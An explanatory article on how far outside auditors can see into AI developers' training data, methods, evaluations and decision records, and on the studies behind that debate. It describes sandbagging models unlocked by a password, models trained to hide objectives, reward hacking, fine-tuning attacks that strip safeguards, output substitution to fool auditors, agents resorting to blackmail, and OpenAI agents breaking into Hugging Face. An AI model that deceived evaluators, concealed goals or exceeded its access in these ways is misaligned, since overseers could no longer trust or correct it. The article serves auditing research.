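# Auditor access to AI training data, methods and internal documentation

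## What could an auditor see beyond a model's answers?

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, its development and its behaviour against criteria set in advance. Audits check whether a system complies with the law, meets an industry standard or performs as its developer claims. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares AI audits with checks on the American car industry, where federal agencies enforce safety and emissions rules and verify the fuel-economy figures that manufacturers disclose. An auditor is a person or body outside the developer who conducts the audit. AI companies more often use "evaluator" or "assessor" for much the same role.

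Most audits of AI models so far have consisted of sending the model questions and reading its answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user. The developer holds the text the model learned from, the code and settings used to train it, the results of internal tests, and the messages in which staff discussed what to do when a test went badly. Very little of this is public for the leading commercial models. Researchers have proposed that auditors should see it, companies have objected that it contains trade secrets, and in 2026 a few auditors began to get some of it.

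### How a model comes about, and what it leaves on file

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, published its Olmo 3 language models in late 2025 together with nearly everything that went into them, which makes them convenient to follow. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), calls the whole package the "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint (a saved copy of a model from one point in its training), datapoint and dependency.

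Developers start by collecting text from web pages, books, scientific papers and code. They then remove duplicates and junk, and choose how much of each source to use. This leaves lists of sources, the filtering code, a table of proportions (the "data mixture") and the corpus itself.

In the next stage, pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text at each point in the corpus. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually followed, so a confident wrong prediction receives a large penalty. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average penalty. From this stage the developer has the training code, a configuration file, a log of the penalty over time, a record of the computing power used, and a series of checkpoints. *Instella-MoE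 Technical Report* (2026), which documents another fully open model, lists two further stages before post-training: mid-training, usually on a more selective data mixture, and an extension that lets the model handle longer documents.

A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant until it goes through post-training. The "Think" version of Olmo 3 went first through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and then through direct preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of answers where one is better than the other. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The grader may be a program that checks whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, or another model with a written rubric. A model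 tends to learn whatever its grader rewards, including things that nobody meant to reward, so an auditor tracing the source of a behaviour has good reason to ask for the grader. The other records of post-training are the example answers, the preference pairs, the tasks, and transcripts of the model's attempts with their scores.

Checkpoints from each stage of training can help outsiders study what post-training changes inside a model. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six pretrained models with their finished versions. It follows the change stage by stage for only three, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus, because their developers had released the checkpoints. Olmo 3 also had three separate lines of post-training from the same pretrained model, one of which skipped supervised fine-tuning.

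Developers test a model throughout training and again before release, and commercial developers usually test for dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. The tests produce prompts, scoring rules, transcripts and results. The developer then decides whether to release the model, restrict it or train it further. Olmo 3's model flow covers data, code and checkpoints but doesn't mention staff discussions, so a commercial case is a better example here. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, during which staff saw failures that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new evaluations from the failures, worked on the model's alignment (roughly, its tendency to do what its developers intend) and added monitoring. An episode like that would probably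 leave incident notes, a record of the decision to suspend access, new test sets and a list of changes to the training.

### Degrees of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and adds two of its own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

Black-box access lets an auditor design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. This is enough to run test sets, write attacks by hand and carry out automated searches that need only the outputs. Cen and Alur regard it as the minimum that every auditor should have, partly because nobody can dispute that the evidence comes from the system itself. They also acknowledge that it can't show some things, such as the developer's intentions or whether the developer follows good practice.

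Grey-box access gives an auditor a limited view of the system's inner workings, and the extent of that view depends on what the developer exposes. A common example is access to the probabilities from which the model samples its words. An auditor can use these to see how close the model came to giving a different answer, and to guide an attack.

White-box access is full access to the system: the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer), the gradients (which indicate how a small change in each number would shift the result) and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). De facto white-box access lets the auditor run any process on the system indirectly, but not copy the weights. Casper and colleagues' comparison lists no other difference between the two.

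Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built the system and how people use it. Casper and colleagues include methodological details, source code, documentation, hyperparameters (the settings of a training run), training data, deployment details and the findings of internal evaluations. Outside-the-box and white-box access are separate, and neither includes the other. An auditor can have all of a model's weights without a list of the documents it was trained on, or have the complete training documentation without being able to query the model. Outside-the-box information can range from a model card, the short public summary that many developers issue with a release, to a full archive of training and testing.

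Other writers divide the levels of access differently. Brundage and colleagues put training data under white-box access in their glossary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses three levels and counts fine-tuning as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues treat it as a white-box technique. So when a company announces that an auditor had "white-box" or "deep" access, the list of materials the auditor could see is more informative than the label.

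### Four kinds of internal record

Outside-the-box access includes four kinds of non-public records, which differ a good deal in form and in who inside the company manages them.

| Kind of record | Typical contents | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The pretraining corpus and its mixture; example answers; preference pairs; reinforcement-learning tasks | Data collection and every training stage |
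| Method records | Training code, configurations, grader code and rubrics, checkpoint histories, logs of computing power | Pretraining and post-training |
| Internal evaluations | Test sets, prompts, scoring rules, transcripts, results, including those from models the company never released | Testing during training and before release |
| Records of safety-training decisions | Reasons for adding, changing or dropping a reward or a dataset; incident notes; approval emails, escalation threads, decision logs | Post-training and the release decision |

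Method records differ from records of safety-training decisions. Suppose a coding model in reinforcement learning discovers that it can pass a test by rewriting the test, and its developer corrects the grader. The old and new versions of the grader are method records, and an auditor could compare them line by line. Decision records would show whether the developer went back to a checkpoint from before the problem or continued with the affected model, who objected, and why the developer chose as it did. This information, if anyone wrote it down, is in emails and tickets.

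Brundage and colleagues give a long inventory of what a company could show an auditor, including most of the items above. For pretraining data, it lists "training data summaries" but not the corpus itself. It also includes sources other than records, such as staff interviews, casual conversations and attendance at meetings. Another entry is the attestation, a signed statement in which management vouches for a fact, so an auditor who relies on one is taking the developer's word.

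For comparison, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's post about its assessment programme of November 2026. According to the post, assessors can get checkpoints and code, the data used for training and tests, the systems that monitor the models, written documentation, and time with the staff who did the work, depending on what each assessment needs. This general list includes some form of training data, method records and internal evaluations. To learn about decisions, assessors can talk to the people who made them.

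### Checking a claim and making an independent assessment

Brundage and colleagues include both verification and evaluation in their idea of an audit. They define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a figure for training compute, and evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, similarly distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how a developer did its own assessment and whether the conclusions hold up, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods.

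Under a November 2026 programme, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for safety risks, is to assess four claims about OpenAI's models. One of them, reproduced in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that "Training did not incentivize subversion", where subversion means working covertly against the developer's intentions. To check that claim, an auditor needs the reinforcement-learning tasks, the graders, a sample of the attempts that scored well and a record of what staff changed during training. The auditor could do much of this work without querying the finished model.

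If the same auditor wants to know whether the model would in fact subvert its developer, the auditor has to run it, preferably at several checkpoints and with fewer safeguards than the public version. This takes tools and computing power. Internal evaluations help show which situations the company has already tried. Training data still matters, but now because the auditor has to avoid tests that the model has already practised on.

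An auditor could review how a model was trained or test the model itself, but neither can replace the other. A model can pick up a tendency that no grader rewarded, and a bad incentive in training may not affect the model, or may affect it in ways the tests miss. OpenAI's offer to Apollo includes selected training data and "training intervention records" for the review, and models, checkpoints and computing power for the tests.

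An auditor who verifies a developer's claim has a definite question to answer. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had such a question when it reviewed Anthropic's argument, in a section of a risk report, about the risk of its models automating research. But the developer writes the claim, and it may not be worth much. For example, a company might claim only that it thought about safety before deploying its system. Confirming that would tell the public almost nothing, so Brundage and colleagues, who give this example, want auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well.

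### Who the auditors are

METR is the best-known non-profit auditor. SecureBio, another non-profit, works on biological risks, and Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, is a commercial auditor, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Governments have their own bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose pre-release tests have found problems that developers then fixed. Academics and journalists also audit, generally from the outside. Cen and Alur reserve the term "third-party" for auditors whom the developer has not hired. The non-profits and firms that see internal records do not fit that category neatly, even when the developer doesn't pay them, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who gets access.

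Auditors' access has grown considerably since METR's early work. Beth Barnes founded METR as ARC Evals in 2022, after leaving OpenAI, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-4, it did not have the final version and could not fine-tune the model itself. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR describing its early work with companies as "informal". Many evaluations at the time only prompted the model as a chatbot user would, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). By 2025 OpenAI was giving outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). In February and March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February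 to March 2026)*. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days on site at OpenAI to investigate, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In October six METR employees received hardware, office space and system access at Anthropic. OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organisations followed in November. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) considered the terms much narrower than the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

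## Why might questioning the model not be enough?

An auditor with black-box access sees a limited number of the model's answers and must infer from them how it will behave for everyone else. Critics doubt this inference for five reasons. The model may misbehave too rarely for a test to catch it, it may recognise the test, or it may have been trained on the test. Its answers don't show what caused them. And the developer may have connected the auditor to a different system from the one the public uses. Each reason has a counterargument, and some of the reasons support access to the model's weights more strongly than access to internal records.

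### Rare behaviour

Suppose a model does something harmful in a fraction p of queries, and an auditor sends it n queries drawn at random from the same population. Each query misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million and n is 100,000, the auditor has about a 90% chance of finding nothing (0.999999^100,000 ≈ 0.905). A service that receives ten million queries a day would still produce the behaviour about ten times a day.

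The same formula can also be used to interpret a clean result. An auditor who has seen no failures in n queries can calculate the largest failure rate p that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean run, which is the usual cut-off for plausibility. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100,000 clean answers, the auditor can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000, which is still thirty times the rate in the example. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour even once, the auditor would need about three million queries. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), a preprint, gives the general rule that detecting a behaviour that appears in a fraction ε of test queries, with probability 1 − η, takes at least ln(1/η)/ε queries.

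Both figures hold only if the test queries resemble those of real users. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test drives include hardly any snow. The tests may estimate very accurately how often the car fails in the conditions tested, but they are of little use to a driver in a snowy region.

Srivastava makes the point precise by comparing two models that answer alike except on certain "trigger" inputs, where one is safe and the other harmful. Suppose that triggers make up a fraction ε of test queries and a larger fraction δ of real ones, and that a trigger raises the expected harm by L on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 1 (certain harm). An auditor who draws no triggers cannot tell which of the two models is answering. So any method of estimating the real-world risk from m random test queries has, for some model, an expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m. For a driver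 who always meets snow, δ is 1. If L is also 1, ε is one in a million and m is 100,000, the expected error is at least 0.226 on the same scale.

But auditors don't sample at random. They look for trouble and choose each query in light of the last answer. Srivastava's guarantee is much weaker against such an auditor. The minimum error becomes (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is less than one in four million with the numbers above. To prove that a determined searcher must fail, Srivastava has to assume that somebody has built in a trigger with a cryptographic trapdoor, which nobody can find in a realistic time without a secret key. This assumption models sabotage, and an ordinary rare fault would be easier to find. The preprint also contains a more hopeful result for auditors who can inspect a model's internals, but it allows them samples of real use that the black-box auditor lacks. Some of their advantage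 may therefore come from knowing how people use the system.

Casper and colleagues reply that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for unusual behaviour) that the usual test sets miss. Gradients make the search far more efficient. They note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who used an open model's gradients to develop an attack, then tried the same input on the closed model. This is a strong argument for white-box access. Internal records would help more modestly, because an auditor could use them to decide where to search, for instance after learning that the test drives included no snow.

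### Models that recognise a test

The arithmetic above assumes that failures occur by chance. But a model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave well on every query an auditor sends, and sending more won't help. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, cite earlier research in which leading models behaved differently under evaluation and imitated less capable systems. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran an experiment to test whether auditors could detect "sandbagging", in which a model conceals what it can do.

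A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which scored below their real ability on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A "blue team" of about the same size had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had trained the models. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are small classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations.

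The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin would do on average. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three honest models. The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a weaker model, and this defeated the methods that used only prompts and outputs. The probes did better and flagged one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the distracting habits.

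The blue team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and got two of the five right. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance every time. It also raised some honest models' scores, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend the method for removing possible sandbagging before a test, but are more cautious about using it to detect sandbagging.

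The result counts against black-box audits and, to some degree, white-box audits. The blue team had no records of the training, which would presumably have contained the password. But the experiment was also harsher than most real audits would be. The red team directly trained its models to underperform, as a developer might if it wanted to fool an auditor, and Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be harder to catch than ones that learn to underperform by accident. A model that reasons its way to sandbagging might reveal this in its chain of thought. The study had only ten models and one blue team across a trial game and the final one, so it can't support an estimate of how often auditors would fail. Auditors can also remove the model's cue by making tests look more like ordinary use, though the developer's logs of ordinary use would help them do this.

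### Scores and training data

A test score supports a conclusion about new situations only if the questions were new to the model. Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 questions right, or 90%. If 120 of the questions were in its training data and it got all of those right, it got only 60 of the other 80, or 75%. An auditor can't tell from the overall score whether the model would get 90% or 75% on unfamiliar questions. The inflated score can make a model look safer than it is if the test measures whether it refuses harmful requests, or more dangerous than it is if the test measures whether it knows something it shouldn't.

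Casper and colleagues list this problem, known as contamination, among those that auditors could avoid with access to the training data. They also mention a deliberate version, in which a developer who knows the tests in advance adjusts the model's output on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

An auditor can avoid much of this by writing new questions and keeping them secret, which works well for a single audit. But writing them takes expert time and has to be repeated. If the developer hosts the model, the questions reach the developer's servers as soon as the auditor asks them, so the next audit needs either new questions or a promise that nobody will train on the old ones. Relatedly, Cen and Alur note that reusing the same data across audits invalidates the basic statistical guarantees.

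Rewording a test question isn't enough either, because a model that has never seen a particular question may still have practised thousands like it. Whether that makes its score misleading depends on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor testing whether the model can write a certain kind of program may not care how it learned, but one testing whether it behaves honestly outside its training exercises has to know what those exercises were. If the model can recite a test question from its opening words, that is good evidence that the question was in the training data, but the auditor learns very little if it can't.

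### Causes and recurrence

Suppose an auditor does find a failure. The developer trains the model on the auditor's examples, the auditor sends the queries again, and this time the answers are fine. Casper and colleagues point out that training on problem cases is the main remedy that black-box findings make possible, and that it can leave the underlying problem in place. The auditor could ask the model to explain itself, but language models' explanations of their answers tend not to match the process that produced those answers. An auditor who doesn't know the cause can't easily tell whether the failure will come back in a slightly different situation or in the company's next model.

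Cen and Alur give an example from social media. Around 2017, one objective in Facebook's News Feed ranking algorithm gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". This amplified emotional content, and the company's data scientists found that posts that attracted the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook detected these problems only in 2019, and the public learned of them from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider who studied the feed might have noticed that it favoured angry posts, but someone with access to the code could have seen the weight of five and asked the company to justify it.

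But Facebook's own engineers had the code all along and still took about two years to detect what it was doing, so reading a model's objective doesn't guarantee that an auditor will foresee its effects. Some decisions also don't depend on knowing the causes of a model's behavior. A regulator deciding whether a model may go on sale tomorrow mostly needs to know how the model behaves. The case for investigating causes is strongest when an auditor needs to know whether a repair has worked, or whether a developer's future models will have the same fault.

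### Is it the same system?

An auditor who only questions a model may not be testing the same system that the developer releases. The developer could route the auditor's account to a more cautious model or apply an extra filter to it. Innocent differences are easier to imagine, such as an update between the audit and the release. Casper and colleagues add that a black-box auditor cannot study the input and output filters separately from the model, and so may credit the model with good behaviour that comes from a filter.

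Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a simple form of this deception. They trained 1,500 small classifiers that sort inputs into two classes based on five numbers. In half of the test cases, the simulated developer cheated by replacing the classifier's response to the requested input with its response to a similar input from the other class. The auditor was a neural network that had to distinguish honest responses from substituted ones. Its performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen substituted response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

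When the auditor saw only the classifier's final decision, it scored about 0.5, and neither more queries nor a larger network made any difference. A wrong decision looks the same as a right one unless the auditor already knows what the classifier would do. The auditor did better once it could see the raw score behind the decision and then the hidden layers (the intermediate stages of computation). The layer nearest the input helped noticeably, probably because it keeps information about the input that later layers discard.

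Outside the laboratory, an auditor has easier defences, such as opening an ordinary account once a model is on the market and comparing its answers with those given during the audit. This doesn't work for models that a company has not released or uses only internally, because the auditor has no second source of answers. Deeper access also leaves the auditor relying on the developer, who could forge activations or documents. Goyal and colleagues expect it to be harder to fake many layers of activations consistently than to flip one output, but an auditor would need a capable detection method and many samples to notice the forgery.

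### The case for testing the model itself

Cen and Alur ask what an auditor could conclude without running the model, using its training data, its training procedure, or its "skeleton", meaning the architecture and the way the parts of the system fit together, without the weights. Two models trained on the same data can still differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, because the result also depends on settings, the learning algorithm and the random numbers from which training starts. Two models with the same training procedure or the same skeleton can also differ in these ways. Researchers call this underspecification.

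On this view, documents record what a developer intended and did, but only the trained model is direct evidence of how the system behaves. When X, formerly Twitter, published the basic design of its recommendation system, the public learned that about half of a user's feed came from accounts the user didn't follow. But without the weights, nobody could work out precisely how the system would behave.

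Cen and Alur also see practical advantages in black-box tests. An auditor can use the same test on models with different architectures, repeat it cheaply after every change, and try situations that have not yet occurred. Such tests may be enough for some purposes. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to obtain a bias audit, which compares the rates at which the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Because the law is about outcomes, an auditor can estimate these rates by sampling. Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access if the auditor has a realistic set of applicants.

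One way to decide when an auditor does need more is to treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, normally that the system complies, and looks for evidence strong enough to reject it. Failing to find that evidence doesn't confirm the presumption, so this kind of test can show that a system breaks a rule but never that it follows it. The auditor can instead presume that the system doesn't comply. For example, the presumption might be that a model gives harmful answers more often than 3 times in 100,000. If 100,000 random queries then produced no harmful answers, that would be just enough to reject it. The auditor could report this as a positive finding, but it would only cover the rate of harmful answers on queries like those in the test.

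What an auditor presumes also affects what developers are willing to show. If the auditor presumes compliance, a company has nothing to gain by volunteering evidence and does best to release as little as possible. A company has more reason to share its internal records when the auditor presumes noncompliance, because it then has to make the case that it complies and can use the records as evidence.

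Neither Cen and Alur nor Casper and colleagues would have an auditor work from documents alone. Cen and Alur accept that further access is often necessary, for example because much of American law takes intent into account. The two groups disagree about how far that access should go. Cen and Alur think full access to the learning pipeline is often unnecessary, since an audit that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to the details of each. Casper and colleagues want the level of access to rise with the level of scrutiny.

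### An auditing game with a planted objective

Several groups have tried to settle part of this by hiding a flaw in a model, giving auditors different tools and seeing who finds it. In the best-known experiment of this type, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and not to reveal it. The objective was a form of "reward hacking", which means pursuing a high score in training instead of the behaviour that the score was supposed to measure. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for.

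*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data. The team that failed could reach the model only through an API, the interface programs use to send queries and receive answers, as Goyal and colleagues note in their review of the research.

The study also contributed some ways to question a model without access to its weights or training data. In one, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. In another, the auditor removes the chat format and has the model continue plain text. A model that has learned to withhold information as an assistant may reveal it in these unfamiliar roles.

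The game is only suggestive evidence for opening internal records. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show how much each helped. Only one team had restricted access, and its members may have been less lucky or less experienced. Even if access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with restricted access.

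Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a version that researchers could repeat many times, so they replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on example conversations and by training them on documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if one of them was right.

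With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box tools. The best one, which raised the success rate to 58.0%, used a second AI model to write varied text openings, which the target model continued outside the chat format. White-box tools helped with some models and lowered success with others. One of them, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3%, because the models began admitting to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those. On the hardest models to audit, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

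Although this result seems to contradict that of the human game, the best "black-box" tools here rely on more access than the plain chat a member of the public has. They need an interface that accepts text without the chat format, or lets the auditor write the beginning of the model's reply, and a developer has to provide it. These tools also work partly by recovering traces of the training data. When the agent got the model that favoured Anthropic staff to write user messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training examples were full of such users. The agent then identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model. An auditor with the training data could have read the examples directly, but no tool in the experiment supplied them, so the experiment didn't measure how much that would have helped.

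Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours planted by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than flaws that emerge more diffusely. *How to train your model organism* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with such experiments. In its tests, an AI agent used black-box tools to look for biases planted in models. The agent was more successful with models that more readily put their biases into words, with a correlation of 0.79. Whether an experimenter concludes that questioning works well will therefore depend on how readily the models express the flaws planted in them.

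### What more access bought in three simulated audits

The substitution experiment by Goyal and colleagues was one of three with the same design. In each, a neural network played the auditor, and the researchers varied its access to the model's internals, the number of queries it could make, and its computing power, measured by the size of its network. They trained the auditor separately for each combination, then compared combinations that performed equally well to see whether more of one resource made up for less of another.

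In the fairness audit, the auditor estimated how much a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. The audit covered 1,650 small classifiers. In the lie-detection audit, the auditor judged whether a language model's reply was a lie. That audit used four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights, and transcripts in which the model was instructed either to tell the truth or to deceive.

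| Audit task | More access to internals | More queries | Larger auditor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (average error, lower is better) | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, given a large enough network | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Substituted responses (AUROC) | Rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little effect beyond the smallest networks |
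| Lies by language models (AUROC) | First visible hidden layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Adds about 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

The fairness result fits what Cen and Alur had argued about hiring tools. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone and mainly needs more of them. For lies, access mattered most, but nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer closest to the output. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of an auditor with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score was 0.98. The value of access also varied between language models. From the text of the reply alone, the auditor scored 0.91 on Gemma and only 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule that gave auditors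 just enough access for Gemma would give them too little for Mistral.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over these resources, with auditors getting more queries or computing power in place of access that a company won't give. The lie detector's other results are a reason not to rely on such trades. With full access and the most data, it became specialised in the type of lie it had trained on, scoring 0.99 on that type but averaging 0.67 on others. On lies in which a model changed its answer under pressure, the detector did no better than guessing for two of the language models, and extra access made its performance worse.

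These findings don't directly apply to internal records. All three experiments tested access ranging from the model's output to its hidden layers, and Goyal and colleagues leave training data, documentation and logs to future research. A company could fairly cite the study's diminishing returns to oppose a demand for every layer of a model when one would be enough, but not to justify withholding documents.

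### What access to training data added

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, varied an auditor's access to training data. AI companies let customers fine-tune models on their own data, and a customer can use this to remove a model's safeguards with examples that each look harmless. The researchers prepared eight models from such attacks and five from innocent fine-tuning. An AI agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. Depending on the tools, the agent could question the model before and after fine-tuning, read the fine-tuning data, or run a standard set of harmful requests.

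The researchers then set the threshold so that the agent raised a false alarm in 1% of its audits of innocent models. It detected 1.4% of the attacks with questions alone, 23.1% with the data alone, and 20.3% with both. Detection rose to 47.7% when the agent could also adapt the standard harmful requests to patterns it had found in the data, and to 56.2% when it had every tool available.

Many of these models misbehaved only rarely, because they answered harmful requests only if the request came in a particular form, such as a code or a special phrase. An auditor who didn't know the form could ask many harmful questions and get only refusals. With access to the training examples, the agent could learn the form and then use it to confirm that the safeguards failed. The agent rarely noticed an attack when the examples gave no hint of it, as with a model that had picked up bad behaviour from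 number sequences generated by another model.

The exact percentages should be read with caution because each set of tools was tested in only 100 audits of innocent models. A 1% false-alarm rate therefore means a single audit, and one unlucky score can move the threshold a long way. One combination of four tools detected only 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, but 59.5% when the researchers allowed 5%. The gap between questioning the model and examining the data is more robust. Across all thresholds, the agent had an AUROC of 0.563 with questions alone, which is close to guessing, and 0.849 with the data alone. Some of the false alarms also had a basis, because innocent fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

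More effort helped, as did more access. A single agent that could question the model and examine the data detected 5.6% of the attacks. When ten agents with the same tools audited the same model and another agent reviewed their reports, they detected 49.4%, with no false alarms.

Auditors of a complete commercial model would have a harder task than this agent did. The agent knew that any fault must have come from one fine-tuning dataset, and it could compare the fine-tuned model with one that the researchers assumed to be safe. A pretraining corpus is vastly larger than any of these datasets, few of its documents are relevant to any particular behaviour, and there is no earlier, trusted model to compare with the finished one.

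## What can each kind of internal record show?

Nobody can read a whole pretraining corpus, so an auditor who receives one has to start with a question that a search can answer. Grader code, test logs and staff emails are smaller, but an auditor needs a definite question for those too. Auditors can settle some questions with these records, but even the company's own staff can't settle others, such as how a model will behave in a new situation.

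### Training data

The simplest thing to look for is test contamination, usually with an n-gram overlap search. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, or of the word fragments that models process. The auditor lists every run in the test questions and in the training documents, then looks for matches. With n set at 13, a 40-word question contains 28 runs, because a run can start at any of the first 28 words. If one of them appears in a training document, the auditor reads the two passages side by side to see whether one is a copy of the other. The auditor can then compare the model's score on the copied questions with its score on the rest.

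Choosing n involves a compromise. Short runs match many unrelated documents, since millions contain a phrase like "in the course of the", while long runs miss copies with small changes. In the 40-word question, changing only the 13th, 26th and 39th words would leave no unbroken run of 13, so the search would find nothing. It would also miss a translation or a paraphrase. Software that compares passages by meaning catches some of these, but it also flags more passages that weren't copied.

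Test writers can make the search easier by putting a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file of a test. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about its model Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the company uses canary strings to keep public alignment tests out of its training data. An auditor could check this by searching the data for the strings, but would miss any questions that someone had copied to a web page without them. Anthropic also states that it built no clones or near-clones of its alignment tests for use in training. To check that, the auditor would have to read the training tasks alongside the tests, because a near-clone might not share a single long phrase with the original.

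An auditor can also search the training data for hazardous content, such as instructions for making a pathogen spread more easily. The auditor can find candidates with a keyword search or a classifier, and can estimate how much the developer's filter missed by checking a random sample of the documents it let through. But finding a dangerous document doesn't establish that the model learned from it, and a model trained without such documents may still be able to piece together the same knowledge from ordinary textbooks. The search mainly helps the auditor decide what to test. Casper and colleagues mention that the data can also inform audits of privacy and copyright.

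Examples that teach an unwanted behaviour are harder to find. Anthropic sorts the ways a model might acquire such a behaviour by whether the post-training data would reveal it. Two of these ways should leave visible signs. In direct misalignment, training rewards the bad behaviour itself, as when a model learns to write code that does nothing except pass the tests, and later does the same for customers. In emergent misalignment, training rewards a narrow fault and the model develops different, possibly worse faults.

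Three further routes would leave no such signs. A model may keep a habit from pretraining that post-training never suppressed. Anthropic believes this is why Claude models acting as agents have resorted to blackmail. A model may also generalise wrongly from examples that are individually harmless but unbalanced as a set. Or it may deliberately produce innocent-looking data while its reasoning goes undetected. Anthropic considers the first two routes less severe, at least at current levels of ability, because it sees no reason to expect the resulting behaviour to be strategic or consistent.

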